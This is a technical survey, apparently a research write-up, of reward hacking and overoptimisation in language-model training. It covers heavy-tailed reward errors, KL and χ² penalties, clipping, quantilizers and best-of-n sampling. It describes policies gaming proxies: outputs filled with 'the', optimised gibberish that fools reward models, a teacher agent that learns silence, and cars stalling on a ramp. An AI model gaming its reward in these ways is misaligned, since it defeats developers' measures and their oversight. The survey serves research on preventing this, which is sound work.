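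Kwa and colleagues built an example of this kind by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO. They used a reward model's score as the true value and created the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted β to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its outputs were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. This shows that a KL penalty can fail in practice against a large enough error. However, the researchers had planted an error that was unusually easy to find, and they say that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

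Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed without changing how it ranks outputs. They raised each score's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At the eighth power, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a β of 1, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. With the transformed rewards, the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

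The collapse is a little surprising, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, no output can be more than 3.9 standard deviations above the average, however large its raw score. But one huge score also makes the differences among the other 15 negligible, so the update mostly reinforces the top-scoring output. That may be how the transformation caused the collapse.

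Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio rather than its logarithm:

D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_{y∼π}[ (π(y)/π0(y))^(α−1) ]

For the policy that raises a one-in-a-trillion chance to 0.001, the Rényi divergence at α = 2 is 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL. With α between 2 and 10, the judge's score levelled off instead of collapsing. Some of this improvement could come from a stronger penalty, because β was the same for every α and Rényi divergence never decreases as α increases.

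### What light tails guarantee

Theorem 4 is the encouraging result. If V and X are independent with light tails, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true value of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The theorem is not quite right when stated this broadly, because an exponential tail counts as light. Let V be standard normal and let X follow the exponential distribution from the table, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Tilting changes the density of X from e^(−x) to something proportional to e^(−(1 − 1/β)x). For β above 1, this is still an exponential distribution, with mean β/(β − 1). As β falls towards 1, the mean of X goes to infinity, while the mean of V rises only to 1. There is no optimum at β = 1 or below, so the developer cannot reach the small values of β that the theorem relies on.

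At β = 1.1, this policy uses about 8 nats, the same budget as in the normal case:

| Distribution of X | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| Exponential | 10.9 | 0.91 |
| Power law | no upper limit | approaches 0 as the proxy reward grows |

The guarantee therefore needs error tails thinner than any exponential, as well as independence. The proof is short because, under those conditions, V has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on V directly with the same β.

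### Accepting only high scores

Kwa and colleagues also study filtering on a graded score, in which a developer accepts any output with a proxy score above a threshold t. They ask how average true value changes as t rises. Both of their theorems about this filtering assume that V and X are independent.

Theorem 5 shows that if X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of accepted outputs returns to the average for all outputs. (The theorem requires a slightly stronger heavy-tail condition, which power laws and the lognormal satisfy.) The proof divides the accepted outputs by their value of V. Very low values are rare to begin with, and values close to the threshold t are too rare to matter because V has the lighter tail. Outputs with both V and X moderately large require two unlikely events instead of one. The remaining outputs have an ordinary V and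 a huge X, and the tail of X is so flat there that a slightly higher V hardly improves the chance of acceptance.

By Theorem 6, if the tail of X is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted outputs goes to infinity.

When V is standard normal, the average V of accepted outputs has a simple formula: it is the probability density of U at t divided by P(U > t). For the three error distributions, it gives approximately:

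| Threshold t | Normal X | Exponential X | Power-law X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

With power-law errors, a moderate threshold works well and a strict one is nearly useless. With exponential errors, a stricter threshold soon stops helping.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of best-of-n sampling. They drew the true value V and the error X independently from various distributions, usually with V varying twice as much as X, and increased n from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, the true value of the winner kept rising. With errors from a lognormal distribution or Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails, it usually rose and then began to decline when n was between 100 and 1,000, which is a KL divergence of only about 4 to 6 nats by the formula for best-of-n sampling.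 With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never helped noticeably.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

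### Errors that depend on true value

In practice, reward errors are unlikely to be independent of true value. For example, a confident fabrication may score well because it lacks the hedging that would have made it accurate.

Even when a proxy is right on average at every level of true value and its errors have light tails, average true value can stay bounded as the proxy score rises. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high score then almost always comes from an output with a large error, and all such outputs have V between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit of average V as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Average V is still bounded with the corrected limit.

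Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when V and X are normal and correlated. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. For a high threshold t,

E[ V | U > t ] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that V varies more than X, which guarantees that a + c is positive and true value rises. Without that assumption, a + c can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, so true value falls by a quarter of a point for every point the proxy score rises. Thin tails do not prevent overoptimisation here, because outputs with large positive errors tend to have low true value.

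Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which V can't be negative and large errors mostly occur when V is small. As the threshold rises, average V goes to zero, the worst possible value, and it falls faster when the tail of X is lighter. This reverses the pattern for independent errors, so the tail of X alone does not determine the outcome.

Kwa and colleagues think dependence also best explains the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. They mention two other possibilities, that Gao's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and that a better search would find heavy tails in open models too.

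### Measuring the tails of reward models

Nobody can observe X directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of U. If U has a light tail, X almost certainly does too, unless extreme errors cancel extreme true values. They tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion.

Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but these scores matter less because no reference model writes random tokens.

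A sample of 16,000 texts provides little information about outputs far rarer than 1 in 16,000, and the power-law example depended on outputs with a probability of one in a trillion. The researchers therefore used an optimisation method from jailbreak research to search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

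A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70), or 13.35 nats. Its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), or about 0.026. (The paper prints minus signs before 1,339.70 and 0.3329, but its totals are correct only with plus signs.) If the scores were normally distributed, the best policy with a divergence of 13.35 nats could raise the average by about 5.2 standard deviations, so this hack gains very little reward for its divergence.

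This is reasonable evidence that the sequence is harmless, but weaker evidence that there is no hack with a small KL penalty. The search optimised only for high scores, regardless of whether Llama might plausibly write the text. A fluent hack with a log-probability of −50 would be far more worrying, and this search could easily have missed it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search the whole space.

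Those measurements date from 2024. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to make their rewards heavy-tailed artificially. But random sampling can miss high-scoring outputs that optimisation finds. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that a top-ranked reward model gave random token sequences low scores but scored optimised gibberish higher than reference answers.

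Zhang and colleagues repeated this attack with two kinds of penalty, feeding the policy's token codes straight into the reward model without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under a Rényi penalty, the tail grew less and the separate score levelled off. The attack gives the policy unusual access to the reward model, so the result shows how a reward model can fail under optimisation pressure, but not how often ordinary training produces heavy tails.

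The shape of the tail can also vary between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape for each prompt and select more cautiously among sampled answers when the tail looks heavy. They report better results than with fixed selection rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But they scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1, so their results provide little evidence about enormous errors.

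### Bounded and clipped rewards

The simplest way to rule out catastrophic Goodhart is to bound the reward. If every score lies between 0 and R, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can raise the average score by at most R · √(K/2). At 0.02 nats, that is a tenth of R. A pass/fail reward is already bounded, so a verifier can't make the enormous errors these theorems require, though false positives remain a problem.

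Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. In the power-law example, a ceiling of 10 would reduce the 0.02-nat policy's gain from 15 to less than 0.01.

The limit has to apply to each output's score, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to the average reward and subtracts the KL divergence. An average reward of 15 already brings the sigmoid close to its maximum of 1, and a policy can reach that average with negligible divergence by hacking very rarely. Every near-optimal policy therefore has a true value close to the reference model's.

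The height of the ceiling also matters. As β goes to zero, training with a ceiling has the same optimum as accepting only outputs that score above it. With power-law errors, a ceiling of 3 would give an average true value of about 1.3, and a ceiling of 100 would give about 0.03. But with a low ceiling, good and excellent outputs can get the same reward.

Clipping does the most harm when true value itself has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping would itself be a serious reward error there, because the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

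Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of limiting rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO for one pass through the data. Another language model then judged how often its answers beat those of the model before reinforcement learning, with an adjustment for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
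|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

The sigmoid reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model prefers the new answer to the reference answer. It rises quickly at first and then flattens, so an answer 5 points better than the reference earns 0.993 and one 8 points better earns 0.9997. A fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced reward hacking in a separate test. Clipping around the running mean probably failed because the ceiling rises with the policy's scores, so the policy can keep earning more by exploiting the same flaw.

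These results support limiting rewards, but heavy tails may not be the reason, since Fu and colleagues did not measure them. They attribute much of the benefit to easier training of PPO's critic, a second network that predicts future reward and learns poorly when rewards are very large. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic, and less evident with Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse even on unmodified scores. The table also compares models at the end of the run, after performance under the unmodified reward had already fallen. Fu and colleagues say that the sigmoid did little to improve a run's best checkpoint and mainly kept performance high for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

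## How far a KL budget lets rare harmful outputs grow

A bounded reward rules out enormous errors, but a policy within a few nats of the reference model can still often produce an output that the reference model produces one time in a million. The possible increase depends on whether the limit applies to the average log-ratio, as with KL divergence, or to the ratio for each output.

### The two-outcome bound

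Divide all outputs into a harmful type and the rest. Let h₀ be the probability of the harmful type under the reference model π0, and h its probability under the policy. Merging outputs into two groups can never increase the KL divergence, so

KL(π‖π0) ≥ h · ln( h/h₀ ) + (1 − h) · ln( (1 − h)/(1 − h₀) )

The two sides are equal if the policy keeps the reference model's proportions within each group. Setting the right-hand side equal to the budget and solving for h gives the largest h that the budget allows.

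Suppose h₀ is one in a million and the budget is 5 nats. At h = 0.411, the first term is 0.411 × ln(411,000), or 5.31, and the second is 0.589 × ln(0.589), or −0.31. They add up to 5.00, so a policy within 5 nats can produce the harmful type about 41% of the time.

A simpler formula is nearly as accurate when h₀ is small and the budget K is a few nats:

h ≤ ( K + ln 2 ) / ln( 1/h₀ )

The harmful type's maximum share depends on its rarity only through a logarithm, so a type that is a thousand times rarer could still reach 27%. A budget of 1 nat would allow the one-in-a-million type to reach 9.5%. A policy reaches these worst cases only if it uses its whole budget on the harmful type, which training would encourage only if the proxy scores that type highly.

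Filtering is much safer at the same KL divergence. A filter with a KL divergence of 5 nats from the reference model accepts a fraction e⁻⁵ of that model's outputs, about 0.67%, and makes each accepted output 148 times as likely. Even if every harmful output passes, the harmful share rises from one in a million to only about 148 in a million.

The difference arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's outputs. Making the harmful type 411,000 times as likely gives a log-ratio of only 12.9, which enters the average with a weight of 41%, the harmful type's share of the policy's outputs. A cap on the ratio applies to each output separately, so keeping the ratio low on other outputs does not allow a higher ratio on the harmful one.

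### Caps that come from the reward

For the ideal policy, a bounded reward with range R caps the ratio of an output's new probability to its reference probability at exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000, which keeps an output with a reference probability of one in a million below 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the cap is about 485 million, which is too large to limit that output's probability.

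With a deterministic pass/fail reward, all passing outputs become more likely by the same factor, which is at most 1 divided by the reference model's pass rate. If that rate is 10%, a harmful output that passes can become at most ten times as likely, however small β is. A graded reward lacks this protection because its highest-scoring outputs may be extremely rare.

Both caps apply to the tilted distribution, but a trained policy may not be close to it. A developer who knows only that the policy has drifted 5 nats can rely only on the 41% bound.

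### Quantilizers

Quantilizers impose a cap by design. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced them as Jessica Taylor's safer alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. Her example of the danger is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by their proxy score and samples at random from the top fraction q. In the exact formula given by *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), each output above the score threshold gets its trusted probability divided by q, and outputs exactly at the threshold share whatever probability is left. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. With a pass/fail score and q equal to the pass rate, a quantilizer is the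 same as a filter.

Suppose each output y has a hidden cost c(y) that the proxy ignores and that is never negative. Then the cap gives

E_quantilizer[ c ] ≤ E_trusted[ c ] / q

If trusted traders' plans carry an average hidden cost of $2 and q is 1%, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most $200. If one in a million of the traders' plans causes a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's plans will.

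A quantilizer is also the best choice when a developer knows only the average hidden cost under the trusted distribution. In the worst case, all of the cost falls on the single output whose probability has grown by the largest factor. The developer therefore has to limit that factor, and gets the highest proxy score within the limit by putting as much probability as possible on the highest-scoring outputs.

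*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about agents, points out that an apple picked at random from a large heap with one rotten apple is probably safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular apple. But it warns that a rich enough set of options will contain some adversarial strategies, which hard optimisation might select.

The bound depends on two assumptions discussed in the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization*. One is that the proxy reward leaves out only costs. If trusted people's work also has benefits that the proxy ignores, such as careful record-keeping, the top-scoring fraction may lose them entirely. The other is that hidden costs are modest for the actions trusted people normally take. The post argues that designers may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves.

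For an agent that takes many actions, a cap on each action still lets the increases in probability multiply across the sequence. With q = 0.1 for each of ten successive actions, a particular sequence could become ten billion times as likely. Capping the ratio for whole sequences avoids this, but the developer then has to generate complete sequences and discard nine in ten of them.

A smaller q gives a higher proxy score but a weaker guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. The guarantee covers only harm, so if the highest scores mostly come from errors, a small q can remove the real gains while the guarantee still holds.

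### χ² divergence

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is a compromise between a KL limit and a strict cap. It averages the squared deviation of the ratio from 1:

D_χ²(π‖π0) = ½ · E_{y∼π0}[ ( π(y)/π0(y) − 1 )² ] = ½ · ( C − 1 )

where C = E_{y∼π}[ π(y)/π0(y) ]

C is the average ratio over the policy's outputs, and its logarithm is the Rényi divergence at α = 2. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, so a ratio of a million counts only twice as much as a ratio of a thousand, whereas in C it counts a thousand times as much.

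If harmful outputs rise from h₀ to h, they add at least h²/h₀ to C. Therefore

h ≤ √( C · h₀ )

The filter that accepts 0.67% of outputs has a KL divergence of 5 nats, a C of 148 and a largest ratio of 148. The table gives the highest share that an output type could reach under each of these three limits:

| Share under π0 | KL ≤ 5 nats | C ≤ 148 | Every ratio ≤ 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 80% | 38% | 15% |
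| 1 in a million | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 1 in a billion | 27% | 0.04% | 0.000015% |
| 1 in a trillion | 20% | 0.001% | 0.000000015% |

The same limits apply to good outputs. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy with a ratio cap of 148 can solve it at most 15% of the time, while one within 5 nats could reach 80%. Stricter limits are therefore most attractive when harmful outputs are much rarer under π0 than the outputs the developer wants.

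### Reward errors and coverage

χ² divergence also measures how far a developer can trust a reward model after the policy moves. Let δ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the reference model's outputs. For any policy, a standard inequality gives

E_{y∼π}[ |r(y) − V(y)| ] ≤ √C · δ

For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an error δ of 0.05, the average error under a policy with C = 4 is at most 0.1. At C = 148, the bound is 0.61, which is too large to be very useful.

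Bounding the KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee from δ alone. Suppose the proxy is wrong by a full point on a one-in-a-million output type and correct everywhere else. Then δ is only 0.001, but a policy within 5 nats could have an average error of 0.41. If instead C ≤ 148, the average error is at most 0.012.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this property to modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution, so that β · log(π(y)/π0(y)) stands in for the reward, and fits that quantity to people's choices. The new method, χPO, uses this instead:

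β · [ π(y)/π0(y) + log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ]

The added ratio corresponds to a χ² penalty on top of the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and R, this limits the optimal policy's ratios to about 1 + R/β, rather than exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 instead of about 22,000. The researchers keep the KL term because, with a χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some outputs zero probability, and the rearrangement then fails.

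They illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer half the time, and its reward is known to be 0.5. Two answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference comparisons. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the comparisons often contain neither, so the fitted reward may confuse them. The fourth answer is common and worthless. If n is 10,000 and the fitted reward has the two rare answers the wrong way round, the formulas for the two optimal policies give these probabilities:

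| β | Safe answer, KL | Wrong rare answer, KL | Safe answer, χ² + KL | Wrong rare answer, χ² + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.1% | 79% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.5% | 96% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The KL policy works well at β = 0.1 but fails badly at 0.05, while the other policy works well at both. In this example, a developer who chose β correctly would lose little by using KL alone. Huang and colleagues say that DPO fails at every β in a more elaborate example.

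The general guarantee for χPO depends on coverage, meaning how well the reference model's outputs represent those of the policy a developer would like to match. That policy's C measures coverage, and a lower C means better coverage. A policy that always gives one particular answer has a C of 1,000 if the reference model gives that answer once in a thousand samples. With a well-chosen β, χPO falls short of any given policy by an amount roughly proportional to √(C/n). Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent.

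The proof assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which can be circular.

In an experiment with summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with both methods, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline. These are the win rates:

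| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods' best scores are practically equal, so the benefit of χPO is that it better tolerates a poor β or too much training. Some of that tolerance comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. It still lost 8 points over four passes at β = 0.05, so it did not eliminate overoptimisation.

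### Best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward

Three of the same researchers later applied these ideas to choosing among sampled answers without retraining the model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that poor coverage limits every method that relies on the reference model's samples and an imperfect reward. For any such method, there are cases where the selected answer falls short of a given comparison policy by at least ¼ · √C · δ, where C is that policy's coverage coefficient.

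Best-of-n sampling caps the ratio at n, because an output can be selected only if it is one of the n draws. For example, best-of-1,000 produces a one-in-a-million output at most 0.1% of the time. C is therefore also at most n for the selected outputs, so their average reward error can't exceed √n · δ.

A larger n makes the draws more likely to include a good answer but weakens this bound on the error. If we ignore constants and logarithms and let rewards run from 0 to 1, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most about C/n + √n · δ. With C = 10 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 1.0 at n = 10, 0.19 at n = 160 and 1.0 again at n = 10,000. The theoretical minimum is about √10 × 0.01, or 0.03. The researchers prove that in some cases no choice of n brings best-of-n close to that minimum.

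An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws a batch of answers, uses their scores to estimate a threshold λ, and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to the larger of 0 and (r(y) − λ)/β. The accepted answers approximately follow the optimal distribution under a χ² penalty. Because acceptance above the threshold rises linearly with the score, not exponentially, the method needs roughly R/β draws, while rejection sampling from the KL-penalised optimum can need exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 20 draws compared with 485 million.

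Here β controls caution and n controls only the amount of computation, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. But the best β still depends on the coverage and the reward error, which a developer may not know.

The experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more than the new method on GSM8K (13.1% against 12.4%) but less on a harder set of mathematics problems (21.7% against 26.7%). Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers chose its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

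They suspect that best-of-n did well because every answer was either correct or incorrect. The ideal policy then makes all correct answers more likely by the same factor. The average ratio therefore equals the largest ratio, and in theory best-of-n should be close to optimal. Grading whole proofs, where some correct answers are better than others, might show a larger difference.

### When the reference model only predicts trusted people

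All these limits measure distance from the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can be the wrong distance to control, because the reference model only imitates people the developers trust, and a policy close to the reference model can still behave very differently from those people.

For example, suppose trusted people never take some action, and a predictive model gives it a probability of 0.001. The model is an excellent predictor, since the KL divergence of the people from the model is about 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

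Cohen and colleagues build on this with a theorem about an ideal Bayesian predictor. The predictor considers every computer program that might describe people's behaviour, and gives a program of b bits a prior weight of 2^(−b). The argument also assumes that the proxy is imperfect enough for near-maximal reward to be dangerous. The steps are as follows:

1. Take any program that fits people's behaviour so far, and choose an event that has never happened.
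2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event, then switches to pursuing near-maximal reward.
3. If the switch adds Δ bits, the second program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. No past data can tell them apart, so this ratio never changes.
4. After the event, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ).
5. A policy that adopts this behaviour costs at most about Δ · ln 2 nats over the agent's whole future.

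The paper divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound. If Δ is 20 bits, the behaviour starts with a probability of about one in a million. Adopting it permanently would require a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats, and a 5-nat budget would allow it about 41% of the time by the two-outcome bound.

More training data helps very little, because the bound doesn't depend on how much data the predictor has seen. Data helps only by making simple events familiar, so that they can no longer be triggers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

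Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would be worse. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

### The silent teacher

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. The agent earned a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a smaller model. The researchers built the KL limit into the policy itself, with a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

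The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to fall silent too and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

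In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

They also argue that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. But that comparison works only if the agent behaves this way in nearly every conversation. If it did so in half of them, such teachers would have to appear in fewer than about one human conversation in two billion for the two-outcome bound to put the agent more than 10 nats from human behaviour. This might be true, but it's much harder to judge.

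The experiment clearly shows that a policy can incur most of its KL divergence on entering a simple pattern and add little by staying there. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and its tendency to continue the silence may be an ordinary flaw in how it handles repetition.

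The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. A short program for maximising reward may need a search too long for a neural network to carry out. The KL budget needed also depends on Δ. If Δ is 200 bits, permanent reward-seeking could need as much as 139 nats, though 5 nats would still allow it about 4% of the time. Cohen and colleagues accept that their predictor is unrealistic, but argue that a failure in such careful reasoning should worry anyone building systems that approach it.

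### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, based on earlier work by two of them. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. If three models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the cautious model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

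If the set contains the true description of the people, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy within K nats of the cautious model is therefore within K nats of the people, and it cannot take an action they would never take. The developer can enlarge the set until it is as likely as desired to contain the true description, but a larger set means more disagreement and more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

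Nobody knows how to compute this model for realistic tasks. A group of neural networks could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the method to lose some capability, since a policy tied to human behaviour may miss strategies that no person would try.

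A KL budget gives its strongest guarantee for actions that trusted people never take. If they take a harmful action once in a million times, a 5-nat budget lets the policy take it up to 41% of the time, even if the model of them is perfect. Preventing that would also require a cap on the ratio of the policy's probability of an action to the model's.

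## When similar outputs have different effects

KL divergence compares how likely two models are to write each text. Users care more about what the text does, such as whether a program works or an agent deletes a file. These effects can differ greatly between two models even when the KL divergence between them is small.

### When a small divergence limits effects

Suppose an agent writes a command, reads the computer's reply, writes another command, and so on. Call the full record of an episode its history. The environment is fixed if it responds to the same history with the same probabilities, whichever model wrote the commands. The probability of a history is then the product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment's factors are the same for both models and cancel in the ratio, so

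KL(histories) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(· | h_t) ‖ π0(· | h_t) ) ]

where h_t is the history before token t.

An effect, such as whether a database survives, depends on the history and perhaps on later chance events that work the same way for both models. Many histories lead to the same effect. Merging them can never increase the divergence, just as merging outputs into two groups could not. Therefore

KL(effects) ≤ KL(histories)

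By the data-processing inequality, if the histories differ by only 0.02 nats in total, no effect can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely. An effect with a probability of one in a million under the reference model can reach at most about 0.3%. These limits apply to every effect of the episode, including those the developer never thought to measure.

### Why the limit rarely helps

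Trained models are seldom that close to the reference model. At 0.01 nats per token, an episode of 2,000 tokens has a total divergence of 20 nats. The inequality then allows an effect that has a one in 485 million chance under the reference model to become certain under the trained model. Keeping the total to 0.02 nats would require an average of 0.00001 nats per token.

A per-token average also hides where the change occurs. Suppose one of an agent's 2,000 tokens determines whether it keeps or deletes a backup, and the reference model chooses deletion 1% of the time. If training raises that probability to 90% and changes nothing else, the total divergence is 3.8 nats, or about 0.002 nats per token. A developer who watched the average would see less drift than in the previous example, though the agent now usually deletes the backup. Real training seems to concentrate its changes. *Sparse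 but Critical* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers, and finds that only a small fraction of their token distributions differ substantially.

Some effects depend on many conversations at once. Suppose an assistant recommends one of two similar banks, and training raises the first bank's share of recommendations from 50% to 51%. The divergence is 0.0002 nats per conversation, which no user could notice. Over a million independent conversations, it adds up to 200 nats, and the first bank gets about 10,000 more recommendations, which is 20 times the standard deviation of the total. Anything triggered when the first bank gets more than 505,000 recommendations goes from practically impossible to practically certain.

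The environment may also change in response to the model. If fraudsters discover that a new model approves a certain kind of refund request, they will send more of those requests. Developers measure KL divergence on their training prompts, so a small value doesn't limit what the model does with other prompts.

### Defining reward hacking by correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study agents that act over many steps. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

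One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a car trained on average speed learns to stop on the on-ramp and stay there. Traffic on the highway no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rises, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

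The correlation requirement excludes cases that few people would call hacking. For example, training on the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but nobody would have chosen that negative as a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an earlier definition of unhackable proxies was too strict, because only rescaled copies of the true reward qualified.

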